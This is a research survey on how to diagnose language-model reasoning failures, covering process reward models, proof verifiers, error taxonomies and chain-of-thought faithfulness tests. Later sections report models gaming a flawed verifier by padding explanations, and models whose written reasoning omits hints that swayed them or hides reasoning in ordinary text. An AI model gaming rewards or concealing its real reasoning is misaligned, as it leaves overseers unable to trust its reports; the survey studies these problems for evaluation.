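One mechanism shows how misleading "never solved" can be. In a repeat of the experiment with another model, Ministral 3 8B, the radar problem was among those that got no worked examples. The model's success rate on it started at zero. General training on its own correct solutions to other problems raised the rate to somewhere between 0.2% and 1.1%, and reinforcement learning did the rest. Nobody had supplied the formula, so the model must have been able to reach it somehow. (The repeat as a whole pointed the same way as the original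 experiment, but with only three mechanisms as controls it missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.)

Ran and colleagues don't claim that the unlearned formulas were absent, because a limited number of failures can't establish that a model lacks the knowledge. They add that their results can't distinguish between a formula missing from memory and one the model can't retrieve while solving a problem. They are right to be cautious, since by the standard of a fair test, their results show at most that the method was missing under the conditions they tried.

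Success after training also doesn't show that the model has learned to check which formula applies. The logarithmic formula gives nearly the right answer for small increases too, so a model could learn to use it every time and pass both halves of the pair. Likewise, a model that always used the last disease rate mentioned in the question could get the clinic patient right without identifying the patient's group. Training on correct answers made the models slightly worse at judging whether the standard formula was valid, even for mechanisms they had learned to solve.

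Developers can use these results even though this question is still open. Sampling a model a few dozen times gives a good idea of whether rewards alone will fix a failure or whether the model needs worked examples. However, the training experiments used only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Checking a theorem's premises

A mathematical theorem has stated conditions, so an evaluator can ask a model directly whether they hold. In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked small models whether the Pythagorean theorem applies to a triangle, and varied one of its angles. The correct answer was yes only at 90°. The models often leaned towards yes at other angles, especially when the question contained the words "right angle". Some of these questions may have been confusing, since a triangle with an 80° angle can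 also have a right angle.

The same models also made binding faults. A tangent to a circle is perpendicular to the radius at the point where they meet. The models seemed to associate tangents with right angles, but they often assigned the 90° to the wrong angle in the figure.

Peng and colleagues think models misapply theorems because ordinary training on worked solutions teaches them to associate theorems with keywords. Such training lowered one small Llama model's score on a mathematics test from 30.6% to 23.4%, while training on theorems with their conditions stated raised it to 39.4%. But a Mistral model improved with both kinds of training, so worked solutions aren't always harmful.

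In *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether a lemma, a proven result used as a step in a larger proof, met its conditions and whether its conclusion would help. They then edited statements so that the conditions failed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B judged 71.9% of the edited cases correctly, and training that included such cases raised this to 87.8%. After the same training without them, accuracy on edited cases fell to 19.1%, apparently because the model had learned to accept almost any lemma, though it did very well on ordinary ones.

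A model can get a perfect score on a test made up only of broken cases by rejecting everything. Llama-3.1-8B judged 89.2% of the edited cases correctly before any training but did much worse on ordinary lemmas, so it may simply have been inclined to reject lemmas. *Euston* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing 200 true statements with 200 false ones, so that a model that rejects all of them scores 50%. The same caution applies to BrokenArXiv, a test described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that asks models to prove plausible but false versions of theorems from recent papers.

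After the lemma training taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B to check conditions, its accuracy on Huang and colleagues' hard edits rose only from 33.7% to 35.1%. As with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model can correctly reject a method that doesn't apply and still lack a method that works.

Current frontier models still make condition faults, but on much harder problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* examines 45 questions, out of 462 with sound answer keys, that GPT-5.6-Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. In one question, a projectile explodes in flight, and all four attempts applied a centre-of-mass argument to the places where the fragments land. The argument describes the fragments at a single moment, but they can land at different times. In another, three attempts copied a minus sign from a paper that computes a related but different quantity. *Failure Modes of Large Language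 Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes similar errors, in which models use real theorems where their conditions don't hold.

The audit doesn't report how many of the 45 were condition faults, and a repeated wrong answer alone can't show whether the model overlooked the condition or had no other method. An evaluator could learn more by writing two new versions of the projectile problem, one in which all the fragments land together and one that adds a warning about the landing times to the original. If the model solves the first and the warning is enough to correct its original answer, it had the method it needed but failed to check the condition.

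## Checking the written solution step by step

All the tests so far compare final answers. When a model writes out its working, an evaluator can also check it line by line to find where it goes wrong. This works well for execution slips, such as the misplaced decimal point in the disease question. It works much less well for telling a missing method from a misapplied one, because a wrong line rarely shows why the model wrote it. The evaluator also has to assume that the written steps are the ones the model used, although it may have reached its answer some other way.

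### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

Much of the work on checking steps grew out of model training. A developer training a model on maths problems can reward it for a right final answer (outcome supervision) or for each sound step (process supervision). *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) credits this distinction to a 2022 paper by Uesato and colleagues. Outcome supervision is much easier to run, but it gives the full reward to a model that reaches the right answer by an unsound method, such as subtracting 9 from 90 in the clinic patient problem.

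Nobody can mark millions of steps by hand, so developers train a second model, called a process reward model, to score the steps of a solution and not only its final answer. The best-known early training set, PRM800K, comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) by Lightman and colleagues, who had people mark each step of many maths solutions as good, neutral or bad. They and several later groups found that process reward models improved mathematical reasoning more than models that score only the answer.

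Human marks are expensive and imperfect. As Pisano and Navigli point out, markers qualified to work on the final dataset if they matched reference labels more than 75% of the time, so in the worst case nearly a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

### A wrong step with a good score

Math-Shepherd, a 2024 dataset by Wang and colleagues, replaced the human markers with sampling. To score step i, the software cuts the solution off after that step and has a language model finish it N times. If K of the N continuations reach the right answer, the label is

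$$r_i = \frac{K}{N}$$

This requires only an answer key, so it scales well. But it measures how useful a step is for reaching the answer, not whether the step is correct.

Take the disease question again, and suppose a model writes these steps:

1. 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 of people are ill and test positive.
2. 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.891 of people are healthy and test positive.
3. That would be 89% of everyone, which is far too many. It should be 0.0891.
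4. 0.009 / 0.0981 = 9.2%.

A human would mark step 2 as bad. Now suppose the software cuts the solution after each step and samples 16 continuations, with these results:

| Cut after | Is the step correct? | Continuations that reach 9.2% | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Yes | 14 of 16 | 0.88 |
| Step 2 | No | 12 of 16 | 0.75 |
| Step 3 | Yes | 16 of 16 | 1.00 |

Most continuations correct the absurd 89%, so the wrong step gets a label of 0.75. A process reward model trained on such labels learns to give a high score to a step with a misplaced decimal point. Conversely, a correct first step gets a label of 0 if the problem is too hard for the model to finish. The label therefore depends on the model that writes the continuations as well as on the step.

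The labels are also noisy. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, use a dataset with 16 continuations per step and stress that K/N is only an estimate. If the true chance of recovering from step 2 is 75%, the count will fall between 9 and 15 about 96% of the time, giving a label between 0.56 and 0.94. They train their reward model to predict both the score and its reliability. This improved its choice among 16 candidate answers by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model.

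Other researchers have changed what the label measures. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) describes an earlier method that adds a term for the change since the previous step. In the example, this would at least penalise step 2 for the drop from 0.88 to 0.75. The paper's own method skips most of the sampling and measures how much a step raises the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, compared with some plausible wrong ones. It cut labelling time by 84%, but it still rewards steps for leading towards the answer.

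Pisano and Navigli avoid the problem by using puzzles that a computer can solve perfectly, including the Tower of Hanoi. A planning program gives each move a score:

| Move | Score |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Has to be undone later | 0.5 |
| Legal, but not on any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| On a shortest solution | 1 |

This method produced almost a million labelled steps, and adding them to the usual training data improved reward models on mathematical and other reasoning. The labels are more informative than most because they distinguish illegal moves from legal but useless ones. But the software picks the candidate moves at random, so the bad ones don't result from a misunderstanding.

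### Finding the first error

In ProcessBench, the standard test for step verifiers, the verifier must find the first incorrect step in a worked solution. PRMBench tests process reward models in finer detail. Lee and colleagues trained four versions of a 4-billion-parameter reward model, changing only the labels. On PRMBench, the version trained on sampled continuations scored 38.8, and the best version, which combined sampling with their own method, scored 60.7.

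Reward models can also do worse outside mathematics, which supplies most of their training data. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had fifteen engineering experts mark 300 solutions step by step, then ran three process reward models on the same solutions. The best model ranked steps fairly well, scoring a correct step above an incorrect one about 83% of the time. But in solutions with right answers, three out of four steps it flagged as incorrect were actually correct. Such solutions contain few incorrect steps, so false alarms outnumber real errors even when the model wrongly flags only a modest share of the correct steps.

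General-purpose models can also act as verifiers. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, tested this on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had marked each proof, and a verifier had to judge whether it was valid and explain any error. These are results for some of the models from mid-2026:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Combined score |
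|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of how often a verifier accepts valid proofs and how often it rejects invalid ones for the right reason. A verifier that accepts nearly everything, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, therefore scores low. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 65.1, the highest of the eleven models tested.

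The gap between the middle two columns matters most for diagnosis. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but for about a quarter of the proofs it rejected, its explanation didn't match the experts'. A model can therefore correctly tell an evaluator that a proof is invalid while misidentifying the error.

Kong and colleagues also criticise looking for the first error, because the earliest mistake in a proof is often an easily fixed slip in notation, while the flaw that invalidates the argument comes later. They therefore had experts read each proof to the end and separate recoverable errors from fatal ones. Similarly, in the four-step solution to the disease question above, the first error is in step 2 and does not affect the answer.

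A model that can write proofs can't necessarily check them. On 31 doctoral problems that appeared in both halves of the benchmark, the models' proving scores correlated only weakly with their combined checking scores (0.21). Better provers rejected more of the bad proofs (0.78), but some of them also rejected good ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the full set, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like details that proofs conventionally omit.

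A verifier can catch more invalid proofs by checking each one several times. The team trained its own verifier on about 2,000 expert markings and had it check every proof eight times, accepting only those that passed all eight. Compared with a single check, this raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted by only two percentage points. The comparison used just 94 proofs, but the trade-off is sensible when missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm.

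### One wrong step, several possible causes

Even a perfect step verifier would find the step where a solution fails, but we still wouldn't know whether the model lacked the method or misapplied it.

*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in its marking instructions. In a survey of 200 students, 40% like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both. How many like at least one? The solver works out that 80 like basketball and 60 like chess, then adds them to get 140. The right answer is 100. Any competent verifier would flag the addition, because the 40 students who like both appear in each group.

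But a solver can end up with 140 in several ways. It may not know that overlapping groups need a correction, which is a missing method. It may know the correction but assume that the groups don't overlap, which is a condition fault. Or it may have skipped the words "20% said they like both". All of these produce the same line, so a label on the line can't distinguish them. An evaluator would learn much more from another ten attempts at the question, or from one with the overlap pointed out.

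The instructions label the addition "False Rule". They give the same label to a solution to another problem, in which Alice buys 3,600 acorns for $54,000 and the solver correctly answers $15 each without writing out the division. Readers can learn very little from the label about the cause of either, because it covers both a real error about overlapping groups and an unwritten division.

### Attempts to name the cause

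Researchers have nonetheless built many schemes for sorting errors by type. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, read 583 wrong answers to competition maths problems by Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, and sorted the errors into 21 classes by hand. Several of these line up roughly with the faults defined earlier:

| What went wrong | Number of answers | Closest fault |
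|---|---|---|
| Misremembered a theorem or confused two concepts | 32 | missing method |
| Used a theorem whose conditions didn't hold, or mishandled its conclusion | 77 | condition fault |
| Put the wrong values into a theorem that did apply | 14 | binding fault |
| Calculated a number incorrectly | 61 | execution slip |
| Reached the right result but gave a different answer | 37 | reporting fault |

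Misapplied theorems were the largest class of error. Misread figures and tables came next, with 69 cases. Another 15 cases either weren't errors or came from a mistake in the answer key.

On this count, misapplied theorems outnumber misremembered or confused ones by more than two to one. But Yoshida and colleagues collected one answer to each problem, so even the 32 cases in the top row are only candidates for a missing method. In some of the 77 misapplied cases, the model may have used an unsuitable theorem because it had nothing better, as seems to have happened with many of the atmospheric formulas.

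They also wrote a prompt with reminders based on the frequent classes of error, such as a reminder to check the prerequisites of every theorem. The prompt improved accuracy in three families of models, which suggests that the models could avoid some of these errors when prompted. Because the prompt contained several reminders, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

For harder mathematics, Kong and colleagues put misapplied theorems in the same category as unsupported premises. This category accounts for 12 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs and 17 of a weaker model's 177. Far more of GPT-5.5's failures, 41, came from misreading the problem or aiming the proof at the wrong claim. The category is too broad to show how often a model misapplies a theorem, and the two faults it combines need different corrections.

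Sorting errors by hand is slow, so researchers may want a model to do it. Samineni and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 200 short solutions, half of them free of errors, and found an accuracy of 57.8%. That isn't a whole number of solutions out of 200, so the figure is probably an average over the five possible labels. Their procedure had GPT-4o translate each solution into formal logic first, which hid formatting errors and lowered the score. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

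GPT-5, a newer model, still had trouble with the boundaries between error types. Yang and Li asked it to write wrong solutions, each with a specified type of error. They judged that 18 of the 100 solutions didn't match the requested type. When GPT-5 judged the same task, it put the figure at 8%. In early experiments with a separate generator for each type, the two types most often mixed up were "misconception" and "wrong choice" of procedure, a distinction very close to the one between lacking a method and picking the wrong one.

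### Engineering problems with every value known

Gull and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that labels of this kind can be meaningful. Their benchmark, EngTrace, which they revised in October 2026, has 150 templates for engineering problems on subjects from chemical reactors to bridges. Each template is a short program that generates realistic numbers, writes the question, and computes every intermediate value along with the answer. An automatic check can then look for those values in a model's solution and recompute the arithmetic. A language model judges only the values that the check can't find.

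Wrong answers contained a lot of correct work. Those from the four lowest-scoring of the eleven models still included roughly half of the intermediate values, and chance matches would explain less than a fifth. More than half of Claude Sonnet 5's 20 wrong answers contained every intermediate value.

Each template also generates 15 versions of its problem, which tests whether a model can use a method repeatedly. On 58 templates, all 15 versions follow the same derivation with different numbers. Every model solved at least one version of at least 54 of these templates, but the weaker models got mixed results on many of them, up to 59%. Since most answers are numbers that a model is unlikely to guess, the models must have had a working method for most of these problems.

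To find the causes, three experts in the relevant field read each of 137 wrong answers from four models. They went through a fixed list of questions, starting with the most basic fault. Did the model invent a value or an equation? Did it set the problem up wrongly? Did it use the wrong formula? They then asked about units, signs and finally calculation, and stopped at the first yes. A calculation label therefore means that everything before the calculation was right. In this table, "conceptual" combines the first three questions:

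| Model | Answers read | Calculation | Conceptual | Sign | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39 | 29 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 39 | 28 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 4 |

Calculation slips were the largest category of error for every model, though for gpt-oss-20b the three conceptual categories combined were just as common. Conceptual errors were rare on easy problems and more common on harder ones. Experts chose "wrong formula" in 28% of their readings on advanced problems, compared with 3% on easy ones.

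The experts agreed remarkably well. The usual measure is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P is the share of pairs of experts who gave the same label, and P_e is the share expected if they had drawn labels at random in the same overall proportions. Calculation slips were so common that random labels would have matched about 45% of the time. The published kappa of 0.912 means the experts agreed about 95% of the time. The fixed order of questions surely helped, because the experts didn't have to decide which of two faults mattered more.

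High agreement shows that the experts applied the scheme in the same way, but not that the scheme identifies real causes. Evidence that it does comes from an experiment in which Gull and colleagues gave three of the models the governing equations, as in the tests that supply a formula. Only gpt-oss-20b, the model with the most conceptual errors, clearly improved, from 81.0% to 87.8%.

The labels even roughly predict the size of this gain. The model had lost 19 points on these problems, and between 9 and 12 of its 40 wrong answers involved a wrong or invented formula, so the equations should have recovered about 4 to 6 points. They recovered 6.8, or 4.4 on the problems that it managed to answer both times. (With the equations, the model ran out of space less often.)

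The flat results for the other two models are less informative. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.4 mini should have gained about 2 points, and the experiment couldn't reliably detect a gain under 4.4 points. Still, if missing formulas had caused most of its errors, the gain would have been easy to detect.

Turning on reasoning gives further support. The experts had read answers that GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B wrote without it. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 85.2% to 96.9% and Gemma's from 87.2% to 94.2%. It adds no formulas from outside the model, so most of GPT-5.4 mini's errors and about half of Gemma's were failures to use what the model already had.

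A Python interpreter should also have helped with calculation slips, but it made no clear difference to either model that had one. GPT-5.4 mini used it on only 18% of the problems, so the result is weak evidence about the labels.

All of this makes "calculation" a reliable label, but "conceptual" is harder to interpret. A wrong setup could come from a condition fault or a missing method, and a model that uses the wrong formula may know the right one but have failed to recall it.

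### When the flagged step isn't the cause

One wrong answer in the study shows how far a flagged step can be from the real mistake. The question asks for the viscosity of sulfur hexafluoride gas and supplies the formula:

$$\mu = \frac{2.6693 \times 10^{-6}\,\sqrt{MT}}{\sigma^2\,\Omega}$$

M is the molar mass, T the temperature, σ the diameter of a molecule and Ω a correction factor. The constant at the front is for M in grams per mole and σ in ångströms, the units in the question. The right answer is 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds.

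Qwen3-235B ended its solution by dividing 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹ and getting 6.762 × 10⁻⁵. The automatic check flagged this line because the result should be 6.763 × 10¹³. It looks like a simple exponent error.

The model made a binding fault before it reached the division. The two numbers it divided are what the formula gives if M is in kilograms per mole and σ is in metres, so the model had converted both to standard units, which this formula doesn't allow. Dividing them correctly with a calculator would have fixed the flagged line but given an absurd viscosity, a worse answer than the model's. The model instead wrote down a number of about the right size for a gas, perhaps because it had learned what a reasonable answer looks like.

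The automatic check ignores factors of 1,000 to allow for different units, so it also credited the model with the correct value of M × T, even though the factor of 1,000 was part of the mistake here.

### Wrong rules behind right numbers

Checks on numbers can't detect a wrong rule if the numbers come out right. To see how much this matters, Gull and colleagues took 60 clean solutions and changed the wording of one rule in each without touching a digit. In one of them, the original step computes the hydraulic radius of a water channel, which is its cross-sectional area A divided by the wetted perimeter P. The altered step reads

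$$R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 \text{ m}$$

Since 6.48 is the area and 7.5 the perimeter, the calculation is right and the stated rule is upside down.

None of the automatic checks caught any of the 60. Four language models, each judging the altered step against the correct solution, did somewhat better:

| Judge | Misstated rules caught | Changed digits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
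| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

None of them raised a false alarm on the unaltered steps. So these judges are fairly good at spotting a wrong digit, which is the error that a computer can check anyway, and poor at spotting the wrong rule, which is where an evaluator would most want help. (The changed digits were one-digit slips in another 60 solutions.)

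A solver who writes P/A but then divides the area by the perimeter has used the right method and described it badly. If using a method matters more than stating it correctly, the method isn't missing, and the judges can be defended. But sometimes a wrong rule does produce a right number, as subtraction does for the clinic patient, and these judges would probably miss many of those cases too. Such cases may be rare. In the 300 solutions that the experts marked, 175 of the 178 wrong steps behind correct answers were calculation slips.

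*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* seems to suggest the opposite. Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted, only one had an unsupported premise or a misapplied theorem as its main flaw. That could mean GPT-5.5 is good at catching such flaws, or that the set contained few of them. A misapplied theorem also usually leads to a false conclusion later in the proof, which gives a verifier a second chance to notice the error.

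*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a study from an ICLR 2026 workshop, tried to score understanding separately from correctness. A model made three attempts at each of 160 puzzles, which required inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new case. A second model then read only the reasoning and judged whether it showed an understanding of the concept. The two scores disagreed in 38% of the 480 attempts, where the model gave either a right answer with flawed reasoning or a wrong answer with sound reasoning.

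These are the right two things to compare, but the 38% is hard to interpret because it combines two opposite problems and must include some of the judge's own mistakes. If half the answers were right and the judge guessed at random, the scores would disagree 50% of the time. Other judges did poorly on the misstated rules, so the 38% could be well above the true rate of mismatch. The study also found that 34% of results were inconsistent across the three attempts.

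### Training against a flawed verifier

A verifier's blind spots do more damage when a developer uses the verifier to train a model, because the model can learn to exploit them. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured this in a setting where a computer can compute the true score exactly. In their non-mathematical task, a model explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request, citing some of the request's ten features, such as the user's role or the tool involved. For each decision, a program can list every minimal set of features that would have settled it.

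The true score combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of the needed features that the model cites:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

One of the flawed verifiers checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so a model could always pass by citing every feature. After training, one explanation cited eight features when only three decided the case. The flawed verifier passed it because its recall was perfect, but its precision was 3/8, so its true score was 0.55.

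On new cases, the flawed verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 before training to 0.667. A developer who saw only the flawed score would have thought the training had worked very well. Training with the exact verifier instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

Rewarding only the decision failed in a different way. The model already got nearly every decision right, so all the samples in a group usually earned the same reward. This left it nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps, as with the formulas that a model never got right. Its explanations were slightly worse after training than before.

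Some flawed verifiers did no harm. When a language model picked out the cited features, the true score still reached 0.865, though only in a single run. Arunkumar and colleagues argue that a verifier is dangerous when it ranks a worse explanation above a better one, especially if it also tends to score too generously. Developers can test for both problems before training by having the verifier score explanations of known quality.

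The verifier that rewarded padding did some damage in all ten repeat runs and clear damage in seven, but the loss was smaller than in the original experiment (0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218). All the models had only about 4 billion parameters.

Padding would also make a trace harder to diagnose. An evaluator looking for condition faults needs to know whether the model checked that the 1% disease rate applies to the clinic patient. A model trained with a verifier that rewards mentioning details might bring up the clinic, the disease rate and the test's error rates in every answer, but still use the 1% rate without checking that it applies.

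## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

An evaluator can safely conclude from a correct derivation that a model has the method only if the derivation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model answers the disease question with a derivation by Bayes' rule that ends at 9.2%, and a step verifier passes every line. The model may still have remembered 9.2% from a textbook and written a derivation to match.

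Researchers often assume that the written reasoning produced the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used traces to build a model or a dataset also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did.

### What the text can hide

The method in the trace can be sound or unsound, and so can the method the model actually used. A reader sees only the written one:

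| Written method | Method used | Diagnosis from the text | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Has the method | Usually right, but a slip in the text may not be what caused a wrong answer |
| Sound | Unsound | Has the method | The model may lack it, and the derivation was written to fit |
| Unsound | Sound | Missing method | The model can do the task but describes it badly |
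| Unsound | Unsound | Missing method | The text may show a different mistake from the one that mattered |

Written reasoning does the most harm when it gives a sound derivation for an answer the model reached by an unsound method, because nothing in the text looks wrong. The method described and the method used can also differ when both are sound. Researchers who looked inside one model found that it added numbers by a quite different mechanism from the carrying it described, though the difference matters little to someone who only needs the sum.

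Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, show how two models could write the same correct trace and work differently. They trained tiny models on arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97, with one written step between the problem and the answer:

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

A model could get 96 from the written step or directly from the original problem. To find out which, the researchers replaced the 18 in the step with another number. If the step now reads 30 − 19, a model that uses it answers 11, while one that skips it still answers 96.

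Models trained on clean examples used the written step. When enough of the training examples had a wrong number in that step, the models learned to write it and then ignore it. These models are far too small to estimate from them how often large ones do this, but the experiment shows why reading the reasoning isn't enough to know whether it produced the answer. An evaluator has to change something, such as the written step, and see what happens to the answer.

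### Planting a hint

The most common test changes the prompt:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

If the model switches and the trace doesn't mention the hint, the trace has left out something that influenced the answer. For example, a model that previously answered 9.2% to the disease question might answer 90% when the prompt adds "a Stanford professor thinks it's 90%". The reasoning in its trace is that the test detects 90% of cases, so 90% of positives must be ill. Someone reading only that trace would conclude that the model lacks the method, but the model has Bayes' rule and changed its answer because of the hint.

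*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) was an early test of this. According to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, it compared similar prompts that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the answers but never appeared in the written reasoning, so the prompt must have affected the answers partly by some other route.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Rewarding models for correct answers made their written reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the gains soon levelled off.

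Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. Models acknowledged consistency hints (35.5%) and sycophancy hints, which present an answer as somebody's opinion (53.9%), less often than hints hidden in metadata or grading code. Young had expected models to acknowledge the hidden hints least often.

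These percentages depend considerably on how the cases are classified. In an earlier study, Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, some of the classifiers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

Young also searched for keywords and found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. Young reads this as models suppressing what they know. That's possible, but final answers are also much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not the prompt contains a hint. Either way, an evaluator who sees only the final answer has less evidence than one who sees the thinking text.

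Helpful hints may be the hardest to detect. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Helpful hints also produce right answers, and few evaluators check the reasoning behind a right answer for faults.

The test shows only whether the model discloses one influence, which the evaluator chose. A trace could omit the professor and still contain the arithmetic the model actually used.

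### Inserting an error

An evaluator can test whether the answer depends on the written steps by altering one of them. In the disease question, the evaluator could change "0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891" to "0.99 × 0.09 = 0.891", delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the model answers 1.0%, it used the altered line. If it answers 9.2%, it either did not use the line or corrected the error.

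Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and also tried cutting traces short and paraphrasing them. They found that the answer depended on the trace much more on some tasks than on others.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked for a pattern in that variation. They took questions that small models had answered correctly in at least three steps, inserted an error, and counted how often the model followed it to a wrong answer:

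| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma initially got 86.5% of the school maths right, 74.8% of the exam questions and 57.9% of the hard tasks. So the model relied more on its written reasoning when the task was harder for it.

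The top row isn't a fair comparison by itself, because the school maths traces contained wrong numbers and the others contained wrong statements. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations. Wrong statements in school maths misled Gemma only 6.5% of the time, while wrong numbers in a difficult arithmetic task misled it 64.5% of the time. Difficulty clearly matters, and Jia and Mu attribute to it 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains, compared with 0.8% for the type of error. But their scale of difficulty is a ranking of the task sets, so it also reflects any other differences between them.

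The 40.9% figure is probably too high as well. When two people checked a random sample of the hard tasks, they found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. Automatic scoring had marked some right answers wrong. The hard tasks still had the highest rate, followed by exam questions at 15% and school maths at zero.

A right answer after an inserted error is harder to interpret than a wrong one. A model that writes "wait, that should be 0.0891" is reading its own working, but one that continues without correcting the error may have computed the answer elsewhere. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the answers that stayed right into these two groups, and the share in the "ignored it" group ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. The low numbers for DeepSeek-R1-Distill could therefore mean that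 it checks its work more, as its training would suggest, or that it doesn't need the altered step.

Jia and Mu say they tested whether the trace affects the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation. A model could do a sum internally, write down exactly what it did, and still give the same answer after someone inserts an error into the trace.

### Cutting the trace short and rewording it

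An evaluator can also stop the trace partway and ask for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first line, the remaining lines contributed nothing to it. Lanham and colleagues used this test to measure how much models depend on their traces. In one family of models, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, they found the greatest dependence at 13 billion.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* disputes whether this test measures faithfulness, because a model that can answer an easy question without written reasoning will look unfaithful. The objection is reasonable, and it also applies to tests that insert errors into the reasoning.

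An evaluator can also paraphrase the trace and have the model continue from the new version. If the answer changes, the original wording must have mattered beyond its plain meaning, perhaps because it carried information that a human reader couldn't see. (Young cites work showing that models can hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text.) An unchanged answer proves little, because a model that ignores its trace will also give the same answer. Paraphrasing is therefore only useful alongside a test that inserts an error into the trace, and there seem to be few recent results from it.

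### How important a step looks

A more patient version of cutting the trace short lets the model keep reasoning from the cut. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut traces from small Qwen3 models after every step, sampled 50 continuations from each cut, and counted how many reached the original final answer. This resembles the sampling that produces labels for process reward models, except that it tracks the answer the model gave, right or wrong. The importance of a step is the change it makes:

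$$\text{importance} = \text{share reaching the answer after the step} - \text{share before it}$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two lines that look about equally important. The share didn't change after the first, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", but it rose from 52% to 94% after the second, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A".

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it very probably changes the share by more than 10 points. In their main set of traces, only 1.8% of steps qualified. They then asked language models to identify these steps from the text. The best model did better than chance but scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements.

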